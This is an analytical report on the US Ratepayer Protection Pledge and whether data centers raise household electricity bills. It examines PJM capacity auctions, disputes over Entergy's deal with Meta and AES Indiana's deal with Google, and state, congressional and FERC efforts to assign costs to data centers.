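The White House list also includes two cases that provide little evidence about savings for households. The White House said only that Entergy's agreement with Meta in Louisiana covers the cost of connecting the data center. In Texas, it cited a data center that the developer Crusoe is powering entirely from its own gas plant and batteries, so no utility's rates are involved.

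### When does Georgia Power's freeze end?

The White House wrote that Southern Company was freezing its Georgia base rates through 2029, but Latitude Media gave 2028, which is almost certainly right.

In 2022, Georgia's commission approved a three-year rate plan for Southern's subsidiary Georgia Power, covering 2023 to 2025. It issued an order extending that plan on 31 July 2025, according to a filing by Walmart (2025) to Florida regulators. A three-year extension would run through 2028, which matches Latitude Media's account.

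The confusion probably comes from a second promise. Georgia Power said that growth would let it lower rates in 2029, saving residential customers $102 a year. The White House seems to have combined the freeze and the later reduction into a single benefit lasting through 2029. It also described the saving of more than $100 as if households were already receiving it.

The $1.7 billion total must cover several years, savings for businesses, or both. At $102 per household, saving that much in one year would take nearly 17 million households, and Georgia has only about 11 million people.

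Before the freeze, Georgia Power raised rates six times between 2022 and early 2025, so households were already helping to pay for grid upgrades, new nuclear reactors and expensive fuel. The freeze spares customers another increase but doesn't undo the earlier ones.

### Have signatories changed their rates since July?

A few utilities were already charging data centers this way, but no utility appears to have cited the pledge as its reason for filing a new data center rate. The closest case is in Ohio, where the regulator linked the two.

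AEP Ohio buys electricity at auction for customers who have not chosen another supplier. If a large data center suddenly joined that group, its demand could raise the price for households. To prevent this, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) ordered AEP Ohio on 5 August 2026, less than two weeks after the signing, to buy power for such data centers separately and charge them the entire cost. A data center must also give 180 days' notice before joining (PUCO, 2026). The commission's chair, Jenifer French, said the order built on earlier protections and on "the commitments under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge".

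AEP Ohio's revised tariff took effect on 28 August. The pledge probably didn't start this process, because the case was probably open well before any utility signed. The commission numbers its cases in order each year, and this one was number 113 of 2026, while a case from mid-May 2024 was number 508. French's remark still shows that a regulator can use the pledge to explain a decision, even though her commission never signed it.

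The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) also has a new tariff for large customers, and in November it publicized a $1.7 billion data center deal under that tariff (DiGangi 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*). TVA cited no existing measures when it signed the pledge, so the tariff is a more concrete commitment than its July statement. The timing alone does not show that the pledge prompted the tariff.

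Duke Energy's Florida utility moved more slowly toward a separate rate. It proposed a large-load tariff with its own rate schedule in September 2025, then withdrew it in April 2026 after the legislature passed a data center law, according to a commission staff memo by Guffey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026). Two days later it filed a replacement with a customer policy, a standard agreement and new rules on paying for construction. The company said the new filing complied with the law.

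In August, a month after its parent signed the pledge, Duke Energy Florida asked state regulators to let it delay setting a rate for large customers. Florida's law had been in force since 1 July, and the state's public counsel, Walt Trierweiler, said the proposal "doesn't attempt to comply with the most basic provisions" of it (DiGangi 2026, *Duke Energy Florida asks to punt on rate for large load customers*). The pledge has no deadline, so waiting did not clearly break it. The regulators put the case on their 3 November agenda.

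## Can household bills still rise if every signatory keeps its word?

Yes. A data center can pay for its own power plant, substation and lines and still raise other people's bills, because it shares a regional grid and power markets with them. The largest estimated effect is in PJM, where the official market monitor attributes to data centers $29.4 billion of charges from four auctions. Household bills can also rise through the cost of regional power lines, fuel, and plants that utilities describe as serving everyone, and through rates based on old sales figures.

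Rates have fallen in some states where demand grew, and utilities raise rates for many reasons unrelated to data centers.

### How one data center can double the price of capacity

In its capacity market, PJM forecasts how much power plant capacity the region will need at a future peak, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every selected plant receives the price of the last offer accepted, and customers fund these payments through their bills.

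In a hypothetical region, customers need 1,000 MW, and 250,000 households account for half of that. Plant owners offer 900 MW at $50,000 or less per megawatt for the year, and another 100 MW at $60,000. An old plant offers the last 50 MW at $120,000. Then a company plans a data center that needs 50 MW.

| What happens | Auction price per MW | Data center pays | Other customers pay | Each household pays |
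|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no data center | $60,000 | Nothing | $60 million | $120 |
| The data center buys from the same auction | $120,000 | $6 million | $120 million | $240 |
| The auction buys capacity for a data center that never opens | $120,000 | Nothing | $126 million | $252 |
| The data center contracts with an existing 50 MW plant | $120,000 | Its contract price | $120 million | $240 |
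| The data center brings a new 50 MW plant | $60,000 | The cost of its plant | $60 million | $120 |
| The data center buys in a separate auction | $60,000 | $6 million | $60 million | $120 |

When the data center buys from the same auction, it adds 5 percent to demand and doubles the price. It pays $6 million, which is what the old plant charges for 50 MW, so it has arguably covered its full cost. But the other customers pay $60 million more for the same 1,000 MW, and that money goes to the owners of plants that already existed.

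The cost of a real auction can jump this abruptly, even though offers rarely do. PJM's total auction cost rose from $2.2 billion for 2024–25 to $14.7 billion for 2025–26.

The pledge's first commitment, to bring new power supply, would prevent the increase if the new plant were ready when the auction began counting the data center's demand. That timing is hard to arrange because turbines are scarce and a new gas plant can take up to five years to build, according to Straight Arrow News' *Louisiana utility’s plan to buy Texas power plant derailed over ratepayer cost*. A contract with an existing plant is quicker but doesn't help other customers, because it takes cheap capacity out of the auction and they have to replace it with the expensive offer.

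### The monitor's estimate

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated the effect of data centers by running alternative versions of the auctions. It attributed to data centers $9.3 billion of the cost of the first auction in the table below, according to RTO Insider, and $7.3 billion of the next, according to Energy Central's *Data centers ‘primary reason’ for high PJM capacity prices*. Utility Dive reported the figures for the two most recent auctions.

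| Year the capacity is for | Total cost | Attributed to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026–27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027–28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028–29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| All four | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% |

The falling share doesn't mean data centers are becoming less important. PJM adopted a price cap after the first of these auctions, which is probably why the last three totals are so similar. The cap limits how much any cause can add to the price. Other supply pressures would have raised the price even without data centers.

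In the auction for 2027–28, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion was for unbuilt data centers, Utility Dive reported. Speculative forecasts raised capacity prices by 61 percent, while existing and committed data centers raised them by 4 percent, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). The monitor attributed $21.3 billion of costs over three years to unbuilt data centers. The association's headline figure is $47 billion, but that is roughly what all the capacity in those years' auctions cost.

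In the first seven months of 2026, data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price through the capacity market alone, or 9 percent of that price, according to Utility Dive. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours (one megawatt-hour) a month would pay about $10 more a month if its supplier passed this on in proportion to use. The actual amount depends on the supplier's contracts, whether it owns power plants, and how much of peak demand it assigns to households.

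Abe Silverman, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, blames data centers for more of the increase than the monitor does. He told Latitude Media that the increases in PJM's capacity costs were "almost entirely due to data centers". If each of the four auctions had cost $2.2 billion, like the one before them, customers would have paid about $55 billion less. The monitor attributes $29.4 billion to data centers, a little over half of that difference. Plant closures and stricter rules for judging each plant's reliability also reduced supply.

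The pressure on household bills is likely to continue. S&P Global (2026) found that PJM's 2026 forecast had the highest demand growth rates of any forecast since 2016.

### Could PJM change its rules?

Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that technology companies cannot keep their pledge under PJM's current rules. He proposes that data centers contract for their own new generation, and that PJM hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. His proposal corresponds to the last row of the first table, where only the data center pays the high price.

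Better forecasts would also help. Lapp (2026), who heads Maryland's official consumer advocacy office, told PJM's annual meeting in May that "the Pledge cannot be fulfilled" unless PJM fixes its forecasts. Utilities supply much of the information behind those forecasts, so signatories such as AEP and Dominion could help by, for example, reporting only data centers that have signed a contract and posted collateral. A utility that promised to act "to the greatest extent possible" would have trouble explaining why it still reported speculative ones.

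In their January 2026 statement of principles for PJM, the Trump administration and the PJM governors called for new power plants paid for by data centers and a limit on what existing plants could earn. The new plants add supply, and the customers who need it pay for it. The limit protects households from the highest prices but doesn't add any supply. In the invented region, a cap of $90,000 would keep the old plant out of the auction and leave the region 50 MW short. PJM's auctions have already fallen short of its reserve target, by about 210 MW for 2026–27 and about 6,520 MW for 2027–28, according to Utility Dive.

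On the day of the July signing, White House spokeswoman Taylor Rogers complained that PJM had failed to carry out the statement, Boak and Daly reported. She urged PJM and its member companies to change how they make decisions and govern the board "before it is too late", but did not say what would happen otherwise. PJM had not signed the statement and was not bound by it, and its rule changes generally need FERC's approval.

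The complaint was fair in that PJM had not yet bought any new capacity under the plan, but PJM had been working on part of it. Utility Dive reported that PJM's board was preparing a proposal for a one-time "backstop" auction in September 2026. Under the version PJM's members favored most, utilities, other suppliers, and possibly data centers would ask PJM to buy a specific amount of capacity for them. Whether this protects households depends on whether a utility that asks for capacity bills the data center for all of it.

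AEP, Dominion, Exelon and PPL all signed the pledge and have utilities in PJM. They are among the member companies Rogers was addressing, so their votes on PJM's rules are another test of what they promised.

### Power lines for a whole region

The cost of a high-voltage line that relieves a bottleneck for several states is even harder to assign to one customer than the cost of a shared substation. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) reports an expert's view that with such regional upgrades, it is harder to determine who benefits and how to divide the cost across jurisdictions.

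PJM plans these lines and divides their cost among its utilities under federally approved rules. Lapp, an advocate for Maryland households, says PJM's last three major rounds of planning included $22 billion of projects, overwhelmingly for data center growth. Maryland's customers are responsible for $2 billion of this and will pay $1.6 billion over the next ten years, although the state has little or no data center demand to help cover it. His office filed a complaint with FERC. A transmission owner would probably answer that the lines also make the grid more reliable for Maryland households. But a Maryland utility could fully comply with the pledge and still have to collect this money, because the data centers are in other states and are not its customers.

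Costs can also spread within a single utility's territory. *AI Data Center Build-Out Creates Unprecedented Risk to Hoosiers*, a tally by the Indiana consumer group Citizens Action Coalition, reports that Duke Energy was charging all its Indiana customers $216 million for network upgrades for a Meta data center, and that Indiana Michigan Power was charging its customers more than $400 million to connect Google and Amazon data centers. Both utilities signed the pledge, and Indiana Michigan Power had said existing customers would not bear such costs. The data centers are customers too and will pay part of these sums, so other customers will pay less than the full amounts.

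### Energy and fuel

Energy prices work much like capacity prices. In each hour, the most expensive plant that has to run generally sets the wholesale price, so extra demand can raise the price of all the power sold in that hour. Data centers run day and night, so they can affect prices in many more hours than air conditioners do.

PJM's average energy price rose 50.4 percent in 2025, while peak demand rose 4.9 percent, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The cost of congestion, which arises when crowded lines keep cheap power from reaching customers, rose 81 percent to $3.2 billion. Data centers can't account for all of this, because natural gas also cost much more than in 2024. Bowring says data centers raised energy and transmission costs as well, but his $29.4 billion figure covers only capacity.

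Where utilities own their plants, fuel costs usually go into a common pool, and every customer pays the average. A data center that makes the utility burn more expensive fuel raises that average. But a new gas plant can lower the average, because it burns less gas per unit of electricity than an old one.

### Entergy, Meta and an old gas plant in Texas

What counts as a data center's cost is in dispute in Louisiana. Meta insists that it is covering its own costs, but a consultant to the state's regulators concluded that Entergy's other customers would pay for a power plant the utility needed mainly because of Meta.

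Entergy planned three gas plants for Meta's data center in Richland Parish, and regulators approved them in August 2025. Entergy announced seven more in March 2026, according to Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026). Together, the ten plants could supply about 7,500 MW, roughly six times what New Orleans uses on a peak summer day. Davante Lewis, a member of the Louisiana Public Service Commission, told Axios that the terms commit Meta to paying for 15 to 20 years.

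Entergy also wanted to buy Cottonwood, an existing 1,260 MW gas plant just across the border in Texas. It described the plant as serving general growth, so all its customers would have shared the cost. Muller (2026), in *Gov. Landry weighs in on Entergy’s proposed power plant purchase*, reported what the commission's consultant, Lane Sisung, thought of the deal in June:

- The average customer would pay an extra $8 to $13 a month.
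- Entergy's shortage of power was "predominantly attributable" to Meta. According to Axios, Sisung argued that Entergy needed Cottonwood to bridge the gap until Meta's own plants were running.
- The purchase and repairs would cost $1.8 billion, which included a "scarcity premium" for a 22-year-old plant with a history of catastrophic turbine failures.
- The owner, Atlas Holdings, had made an unsolicited offer, so Entergy had not compared it with competing bids.

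Atlas had bought Cottonwood in 2024 as part of a 14-facility package for $600 million. Two years later, Entergy tentatively agreed to pay $1.4 billion for Cottonwood alone. Sisung also blamed Meta's demand for the high price. If he was right, Meta would have raised other customers' costs both by creating the shortage and by making it more expensive to fix.

Entergy Louisiana's chief executive rejected this in *Statement from Phillip May, President and CEO, Entergy Louisiana*. He pointed out that more than a year before Meta announced its project, the company's 2023 resource plan had forecast shortages from 2027 onward. He attributed the growing demand to households, gas export terminals, steel and petrochemicals, and said no single customer was behind the purchase. Meta called Sisung's report "inaccurate speculation".

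Entergy's 2023 plan shows it expected some shortage without Meta, but not how large that shortage would have been by 2026 or whether Entergy would have paid this much to fill it. Sisung testified that the near-term need came mainly from the size and timing of Meta-related demand rather than general growth, according to Straight Arrow News. To resolve the dispute, the commission would have to compare Entergy's forecasts with and without Meta and charge Meta for the difference.

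Governor Landry sided with the critics. He said Entergy had promised him not to pass on any costs from serving Meta, and he ordered the state's economic development agency to write a framework for protecting ratepayers when data centers receive state tax incentives. *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant* (Walton, 2026) reported that by late July Entergy was looking for ways to soften the cost, and that an analyst called the deal "increasingly in doubt". Straight Arrow News reported that the company then dropped the purchase but said it intended to try again with a smaller initial effect on bills.

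Cottonwood has not raised anyone's bill. The commission's consultant and a hostile governor probably did more to stop it than the pledge did. Entergy could claim to be keeping the pledge because it never classified Cottonwood as Meta's plant.

Entergy says its agreement with Meta will save other customers $2.65 billion over two decades because Meta will help pay for the grid, but it has not published the calculation. Spread evenly across Entergy Louisiana's roughly 1.1 million customers, that is about $10 a month each. By one estimate, Cottonwood would have added almost as much to the average residential bill, about $9 a month. The savings may still be real, as Entergy (2026) announced in August that the first money from data centers had begun to help with customers' bills.

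Other parts of the Meta deal remain in dispute. Before the 2025 vote, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Wants to Fast-Track Gas Plants for Meta Data Center* listed costs that Entergy's proposal would leave to its customers, including fuel and a $550 million transmission line that Entergy acknowledged it would not need without Meta. It warned that gas plants often last 30 or 40 years, while Meta's first contract lasts 15. Large industrial companies also opposed the deal, citing "unprecedented risk" to existing customers, according to S&P Global.

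In November 2026, one of Meta's gas plants was over its original budget while Entergy sought approval for the other seven (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval for seven*). Whether Meta pays for the overrun depends on its contract, which is not public. Cathy Kunkel of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis concluded in a December analysis that Meta's power build-out could raise electricity costs and expose customers to more financial risk (White, 2026, *Report warns Meta’s power build-out could drive up Entergy customers’ bills*).

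### AES Indiana and Google

AES Indiana's agreement to supply a Google data center in Monrovia, southwest of Indianapolis, is closer to the pledge's terms. Cassel (2026), in *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia*, reports that the companies and regulators say Google will pay all the costs of the $737 million project. The contract runs for at least 15 years and includes financial guarantees, minimum payments and exit terms, according to AES Indiana's *Google pays for what Google needs*. Google, AES and Indiana's governor, Mike Braun, signed the pledge.

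The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission approved the plan on 7 October 2026. It found that Google should cover at least 100 percent of the additional costs of serving the data center, according to New Project Media's *Indiana regulator clears AES Indiana's project to serve Google data center*. AES Indiana estimates that Google will also pay more than $770 million toward the fixed costs of the existing system if it uses as much power as forecast, or about $300 million if it uses only the minimum. AES Indiana's public page gives only the higher figure.

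The main objection concerned transmission. In *IURC Must Prioritize Public Interest in AES Indiana Data Center Proposal* (2026), Citizens Action Coalition asked the commission to make Google pay for all network upgrades, even if the data center closes early. The group feared that other customers could have to pay $74 million for the upgrades, Cassel reported.

Google could leave other customers to pay for the $74 million of network upgrades and still lower their bills overall. The upgrades would cost about $7.4 million in the first year at the 10 percent annual rate used for the invented utility's plant and lines. Spread evenly over 15 years, Google's contribution would be $51 million a year at forecast demand or $20 million at the minimum. If AES Indiana's estimates are right, either amount would more than cover that cost. But the pledge promises that data centers will pay for network upgrades,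 whether or not other customers benefit overall.

The group also objected that AES Indiana kept the contract's length, its rates and the name of Google's contracting subsidiary confidential. Without these details, outsiders have trouble checking estimates like these. Martin and Peskoe (2025), in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, argue that utilities competing for large technology companies can offer them discounts and recover the money from everyone else's rates. There is no evidence that AES Indiana did this, but the confidentiality makes it harder to rule out.

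### When the sales figures are out of date

The Google deal also disrupted AES Indiana's rate case. On 17 June, the commission approved an increase of about $71 million a year, based on the costs and sales the company expected in 2026. According to Citizens Action Coalition, AES Indiana had played down the chance of a large data center coming to its territory during the case. Indiana Public Media's *IURC agrees to reconsider AES Indiana rate case following Google, BlackRock developments* (2026) reports that the group later learned the company had signed one agreement with Google more than a week before filing its rebuttal testimony and another nearly a month before the hearing.

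The group argued that a customer as large as Google changes how the utility should divide its costs among all its customers. It did not claim that households were already paying for Google. In the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026), dated 2 September, the majority agreed to reopen the case because the Google project was relevant to the company's revenues, investment needs, cost allocation and rates. They also agreed to consider the planned purchase of AES's parent company by investors led by BlackRock.

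Commissioner David Ziegner dissented. He wrote that the data center would not be running by the end of 2026, so it could not affect rates based on that year, and that the commission was already examining the Google contract in a separate case. He was right about 2026, but the rates will apply for longer. AES Indiana agreed not to change its basic rates again before January 2030, according to Indiana Capital Chronicle's *State regulators approve $70M increase for AES, less than utility originally sought* (2026).

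Suppose Google's data center opened at full size at the start of 2028. At $51 million a year, Google would contribute about $100 million to fixed costs in the two years before AES Indiana's basic rates changed. AES Indiana could keep much of that unless the commission ordered it to credit the money to customers sooner, as Citizens Action Coalition requested. Without such an order, households would wait two years to benefit, even though Google had paid everything it owed and AES Indiana had charged the approved rates.

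The commission has not said whether or how it will change the June order. Customers could pay the higher rates before the commission decides whether to reverse them (Cassel, 2026, *Customers could pay higher AES rate before state could possibly reverse it*).

### $18.6 billion of requested increases

By the July signing, utilities had asked state regulators for $18.6 billion of rate increases in 2026, according to Latitude Media. This is less than 4 percent of what Americans spend on electricity in a year. Regulators often approve less than utilities request, as they did for AES Indiana.

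The total doesn't show how much data centers contributed. Utilities also raise rates to repair storm damage, strengthen lines against future storms, replace old equipment, and pay for gas and purchased power. New factories and electric vehicles add costs too. Even a utility's experts may struggle to separate these from the cost of serving data centers, because a single new line can replace a worn-out one, withstand stronger winds, and carry power to a data center. Silverman made a similar point to Latitude Media, adding that utilities in PJM were already investing in their grids before the AI boom.

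The total also leaves out many costs that data centers do cause. Utilities usually pass fuel and wholesale power costs on to customers through automatic adjustments, without a new rate case. In PJM alone, wholesale power cost $18.7 billion more in the first seven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to the monitor's figures. A household's bill there could rise sharply even if its utility never requested a rate increase.

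### Where the 40 percent forecast comes from

Boak and Daly's story about the July signing ran under a headline saying that bills "could jump 40%". That figure is the high end of a forecast by the consulting firm ICF that growing electricity demand could raise monthly bills by 15 to 40 percent by 2030. Boak and Daly did not give the starting year or ICF's assumptions. ICF seems to have first published this range in 2025, in a forecast that covered growth from factories and electrification as well as data centers. If so, the 40 percent is not an estimate of what data centers alone will add.

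The forecast range is equivalent to increases of 3.6 to 8.8 percent a year from 2026 to 2030. Electricity prices had risen about 4 percent in the twelve months before the July signing, so the low end would be slightly slower than the increases households were already seeing, and the high end would be more than twice as fast. The forecast therefore gives little support for any single estimate of the cost of data centers.

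### Evidence that growing demand lowers rates

The best evidence against the claim that growing demand always raises rates comes from comparisons of states. In a 2025 study of price changes from 2019 to 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle estimated that a 10 percent increase in a state's electricity demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower.

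The law firm Latham & Watkins raises the possibility in *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills 2026* that data centers mostly expose strains the grid already had. The firm wrote the review partly to help data center developers and operators reduce their risks. Its argument is plausible for aging lines, which utilities would have to replace anyway, but less so for PJM's capacity market, where the monitor attributes nearly half of recent costs to data centers.

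Comparing states can't prove that growth caused the lower prices. Data center companies look for cheap power, so they may choose states where prices were likely to stay low anyway. An average price can also fall without saving households anything. If existing customers buy 100 units of electricity at 16 cents each and a data center then buys 25 at 8 cents, the average falls from 16 cents to 14.4, but every household still pays 16.

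The Amazon study by Beer and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing what each data center paid with the cost of serving it. But it covers one company in four utility territories, and Amazon may be a more reliable customer than a developer that has yet to find a tenant.

The dates a study covers matter most for PJM, where customers began paying for the $14.7 billion auction only in June 2025. A study that ends in 2024 includes none of the $29.4 billion that the monitor attributes to data centers, and one that ends in 2025 includes only the first seven months of those charges.

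## What could hold a utility to its promise?

The pledge is voluntary and has no penalty, so only an approved rate, a contract or a law can require a utility to charge data centers in a particular way. State commissions have approved such rates in about half the country, and some states have passed laws. The US House of Representatives passed a bill, but it stalled in the Senate. FERC ordered six grid operators to defend or change their rules, and most submitted proposals in November.

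| Source of the rule | Whom it binds | Which costs it covers | Sanction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate or contract approved by a state commission | The utility and the data center | Whatever the rate includes | The commission can order corrections or make shareholders absorb the cost | 24 states by July, by the Edison Electric Institute's count |
| State law | Utilities and regulators in that state | Varies by state | The commission or a court can enforce it | In force in Florida and Missouri, signed in Nebraska |
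| Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) | State commissions and utilities that set their own rates, which would have to consider a standard | The full added cost of plants and lines for data centers of 100 MW or more | None for rejecting the standard | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate |
| FERC's June 2026 orders | Six grid operators and the owners of their transmission lines | Interstate transmission, not retail rates | FERC can impose its own rules and order refunds | Proposals filed in November |

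### What a state commission can enforce

Once a state commission approves a large-load tariff, the utility must charge it and the data center must pay it. The utility can't quietly waive a minimum charge to please a big customer. If it signs a special contract at too low a price, the commission can set other customers' rates as though the data center were paying in full, so the utility bears the loss.

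In the earlier example, serving the data center costs $100 million a year. Suppose the utility agrees to charge it only $60 million. If the commission refuses to let the utility recover the difference from other customers, each household still pays $200, and the utility loses $40 million a year. That is more than half of the $70 million that the new plant and lines were supposed to earn for its lenders and shareholders. A utility that expected this would be unlikely to offer the discount.

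But a commission can approve a rate that falls short of the pledge. If the commission spreads the costs across all customers, the utility has to charge the resulting rate, even if it promised the White House otherwise.

A signature can still be useful in a rate case, where the consumer advocate can send the utility written questions and cross-examine its executives under oath. An advocate might ask whether the company still believes that data centers should pay their full costs, and which part of its proposal makes them do so. But the commission has to base its decision on evidence, and the signature is not evidence of what it costs to serve a data center.

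In August, the chair of Ohio's utility commission cited the pledge to explain the commission's order to AEP Ohio, not to accuse a utility of breaking it.

Entergy's signature on the pledge would have done little to settle Louisiana's dispute over the Cottonwood gas plant in Texas, because Entergy denied that it wanted the plant for Meta. Both sides accepted that Meta should pay its own costs but disagreed about what those costs were.

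### Who checks a cooperative?

Most cooperatives and public power utilities set their own rates, so often no outside regulator can reject a bad deal with a data center. The American Public Power Association says many public power utilities have adopted special terms for large customers or are working on them. But a board that adopts such terms can usually change them with another vote. A signed contract is harder to undo because either side can sue to enforce it, but households are not a party to it.

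Members of a cooperative can vote out its board, and city residents can vote out the council that oversees their utility. The vote may come too late to help, since a new board still has to repay the debt on a plant the old board built.

There are exceptions. Kentucky's commission reviews the rates of most cooperatives in the state. The president nominates the Tennessee Valley Authority's board and the Senate confirms it, so Trump probably has more power to enforce the pledge there than at any other utility on the list.

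### Laws in Nebraska, Florida and Missouri

A state law can bind utilities that no commission regulates. This matters most in Nebraska, where all utilities set their own rates. According to the American Public Power Association, Governor Jim Pillen's office said on 2 June that he had signed a law meant to preserve the state's existing power production, set requirements for facilities that want to generate their own power, and keep other customers from paying for the extra demand. Three public power utilities supported the law. Two of them, the Nebraska and Omaha public power districts, signed the pledge seven weeks later, so for them the pledge mostly repeated an existing aim of state law.

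It is easier to hold a utility to a law than to the pledge, as a case in Florida shows. When Duke Energy Florida asked to delay setting a rate for large customers, the state's public counsel could argue that Duke was failing to comply with the law. The pledge has no deadline, so under it he could only have complained that Duke was slow.

Missouri's SB 4 requires the large investor-owned utilities to file special rates for customers that need 100 MW or more. Those customers must pay a representative share of the costs of serving them. That is looser than the pledge's full-cost standard, and the commission decides what share is representative.

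Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026) lists eight other states that have adopted or advanced policies to make large customers bear more of the cost: California, Michigan, Minnesota, Ohio, Tennessee, Texas, Virginia and Wisconsin. Five of their governors did not sign the pledge, so a governor's signature is not a reliable sign of whether a state is writing rules.

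### A federal standard that states could reject

The *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), H.R. 9340, would create a federal standard for what utilities charge large data centers. Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House on 18 June.

The standard in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026) is more precise than the pledge. A utility would design its rate to recover the "full, incremental cost" of any plant or line it needs to add for a data center. The invented utility would collect $100 million a year from the data center, instead of the $60 million it would collect under averaging. A utility would also have to obtain payments or financial guarantees before building anything.

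The rate would have to recover the full cost even if the data center ends its contract. In the earlier example, the data center left after 15 years, when the utility had not yet recovered $550 million of its investment. A 15-year contract with no exit fee arguably satisfied the pledge, but it would probably fail this standard.

The standard also has gaps. It covers only data centers that need at least 100 MW at one site, while AEP Ohio's terms start at 25 MW. It applies only to data centers that request or sign a contract after the bill becomes law. It covers the cost of building plants and lines but not the effect of a data center's demand on market prices, so it would not stop the price increases in PJM's capacity auctions.

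The original bill covered any nonresidential customer of 100 MW or more, including factories. Committee leaders narrowed it to data centers shortly before the vote, Davidson (2026) reported in *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. Google and Microsoft had backed the bill, but the Data Center Coalition criticized the change for leaving households exposed to the cost of serving other large customers, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) makes a similar case. The objection is reasonable as far as household bills go, because a power plant costs other customers the same whether it is built for a steel mill or a data center.

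#### What "consider" means

The bill would add the standard to those that state regulators must consider under the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, but states would not have to adopt it. A state commission would have one year to begin considering the standard and two years to finish. It would have to hold a public hearing and explain its decision in writing.

Many states would not have to do even that, because the substitute exempts a utility if its state has already adopted a comparable standard, held a proceeding to consider one, or voted on one in the legislature. Utilities in a state that had considered such a standard and rejected it would also be exempt. The bill would have mattered most in the 20 or so states that had not approved special terms for data centers and had no decision pending.

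Cooperatives and public power utilities that set their own rates would have to consider the standard themselves. The 1978 law covers only utilities that have sold more than 500 million kilowatt-hours a year to final customers, which leaves out many small cooperatives. A single 100 MW data center can use more than that in a year, but the law counts sales from earlier years, so a small cooperative could sign a contract with its first large data center before it had to consider the standard.

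The House committee also took up two bills that address problems H.R. 9340 does not. One would have FERC set up regional boards to improve forecasts of electricity demand, which could reduce the effect of speculative data centers on PJM's prices. The other would have FERC bring regulators, utilities, consumer advocates and large customers together to discuss how to divide the costs.

#### From 417–3 in the House to 57–43 in the Senate

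The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved H.R. 9340 by 52 votes to 0 on 21 July, according to its *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026). The full House passed it by 417 to 3 on 16 September. The next day, Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote.

Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected that the standard was voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). He proposed his own bill, which would require large customers to finance the grid infrastructure they need. Ohio's other Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, blocked it.

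On 30 September, senators voted 57 to 43 in favor of taking up the House bill, three votes short of the 60 needed. Four Democrats voted in favor, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). The Republican leader, John Thune, accused Democrats of denying his party a win before the election. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted to make data centers cover their own costs by law.

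Both leaders were partly right, because the bill could not have forced any state to protect households but would have required regulators who had never examined the question to examine it in public.

Husted had introduced a companion bill, S. 5028, in July. Mike Lee, the Utah Republican who chairs the Senate energy committee, had said the month before that data center legislation was not a priority at the time, according to Davidson. Neither bill appears to have advanced since the September vote. Both will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

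### FERC's orders to the grid operators

FERC has authority over transmission costs that cross state lines, which state commissions can't control. On 18 June, FERC gave the six grid operators it regulates, including PJM, 60 days to justify their rules for large customers or propose changes. It also gave them 30 days to report how they would ensure enough generation.

The orders covered five subjects:

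- how grid operators study requests for transmission service
- how to prevent cost shifting and make transmission costs more transparent
- data centers built next to power plants or with their own generation
- new kinds of service for customers willing to limit their use of the grid
- how to study new power plants that serve large customers nearby

The orders also apply to companies that own transmission lines, and some of the requested changes concern those companies' rates, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. The orders therefore cover pledge signatories such as AEP, Dominion, Exelon and PPL. But they don't apply outside the six operators' regions, which excludes most of the Southeast, including Southern Company and the Tennessee Valley Authority.

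#### Who pays for a new transmission line?

The most important proposal for household bills is a standard cost-recovery agreement. FERC's preliminary view is that a data center's commitment should probably depend on how much transmission service it requests. In four of the regions, FERC also asked for a way to credit the payments toward the transmission owner's costs, which would leave less for other customers to cover.

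Utilities already negotiate such agreements individually. FERC Commissioner Chang warned that these private deals may not be enough to protect customers, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

FERC left retail rates to the states. It wrote in its summary of the orders that it guards against cost shifting among transmission customers, while states are responsible for preventing it among retail customers. A data center usually buys power at retail, and its utility is the transmission customer.

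Suppose utilities A and B share a regional grid, and a new line for one data center that A serves costs $10 million a year. FERC can make A pay the whole amount, which protects the households B serves. But A's state commission still decides whether the data center pays the $10 million or all of A's customers share it.

States also keep control over who may sell power to a data center, as ISO-NE, the New England grid operator, noted in a presentation on its order. The orders therefore leave in place state limits on buying power from an independent plant.

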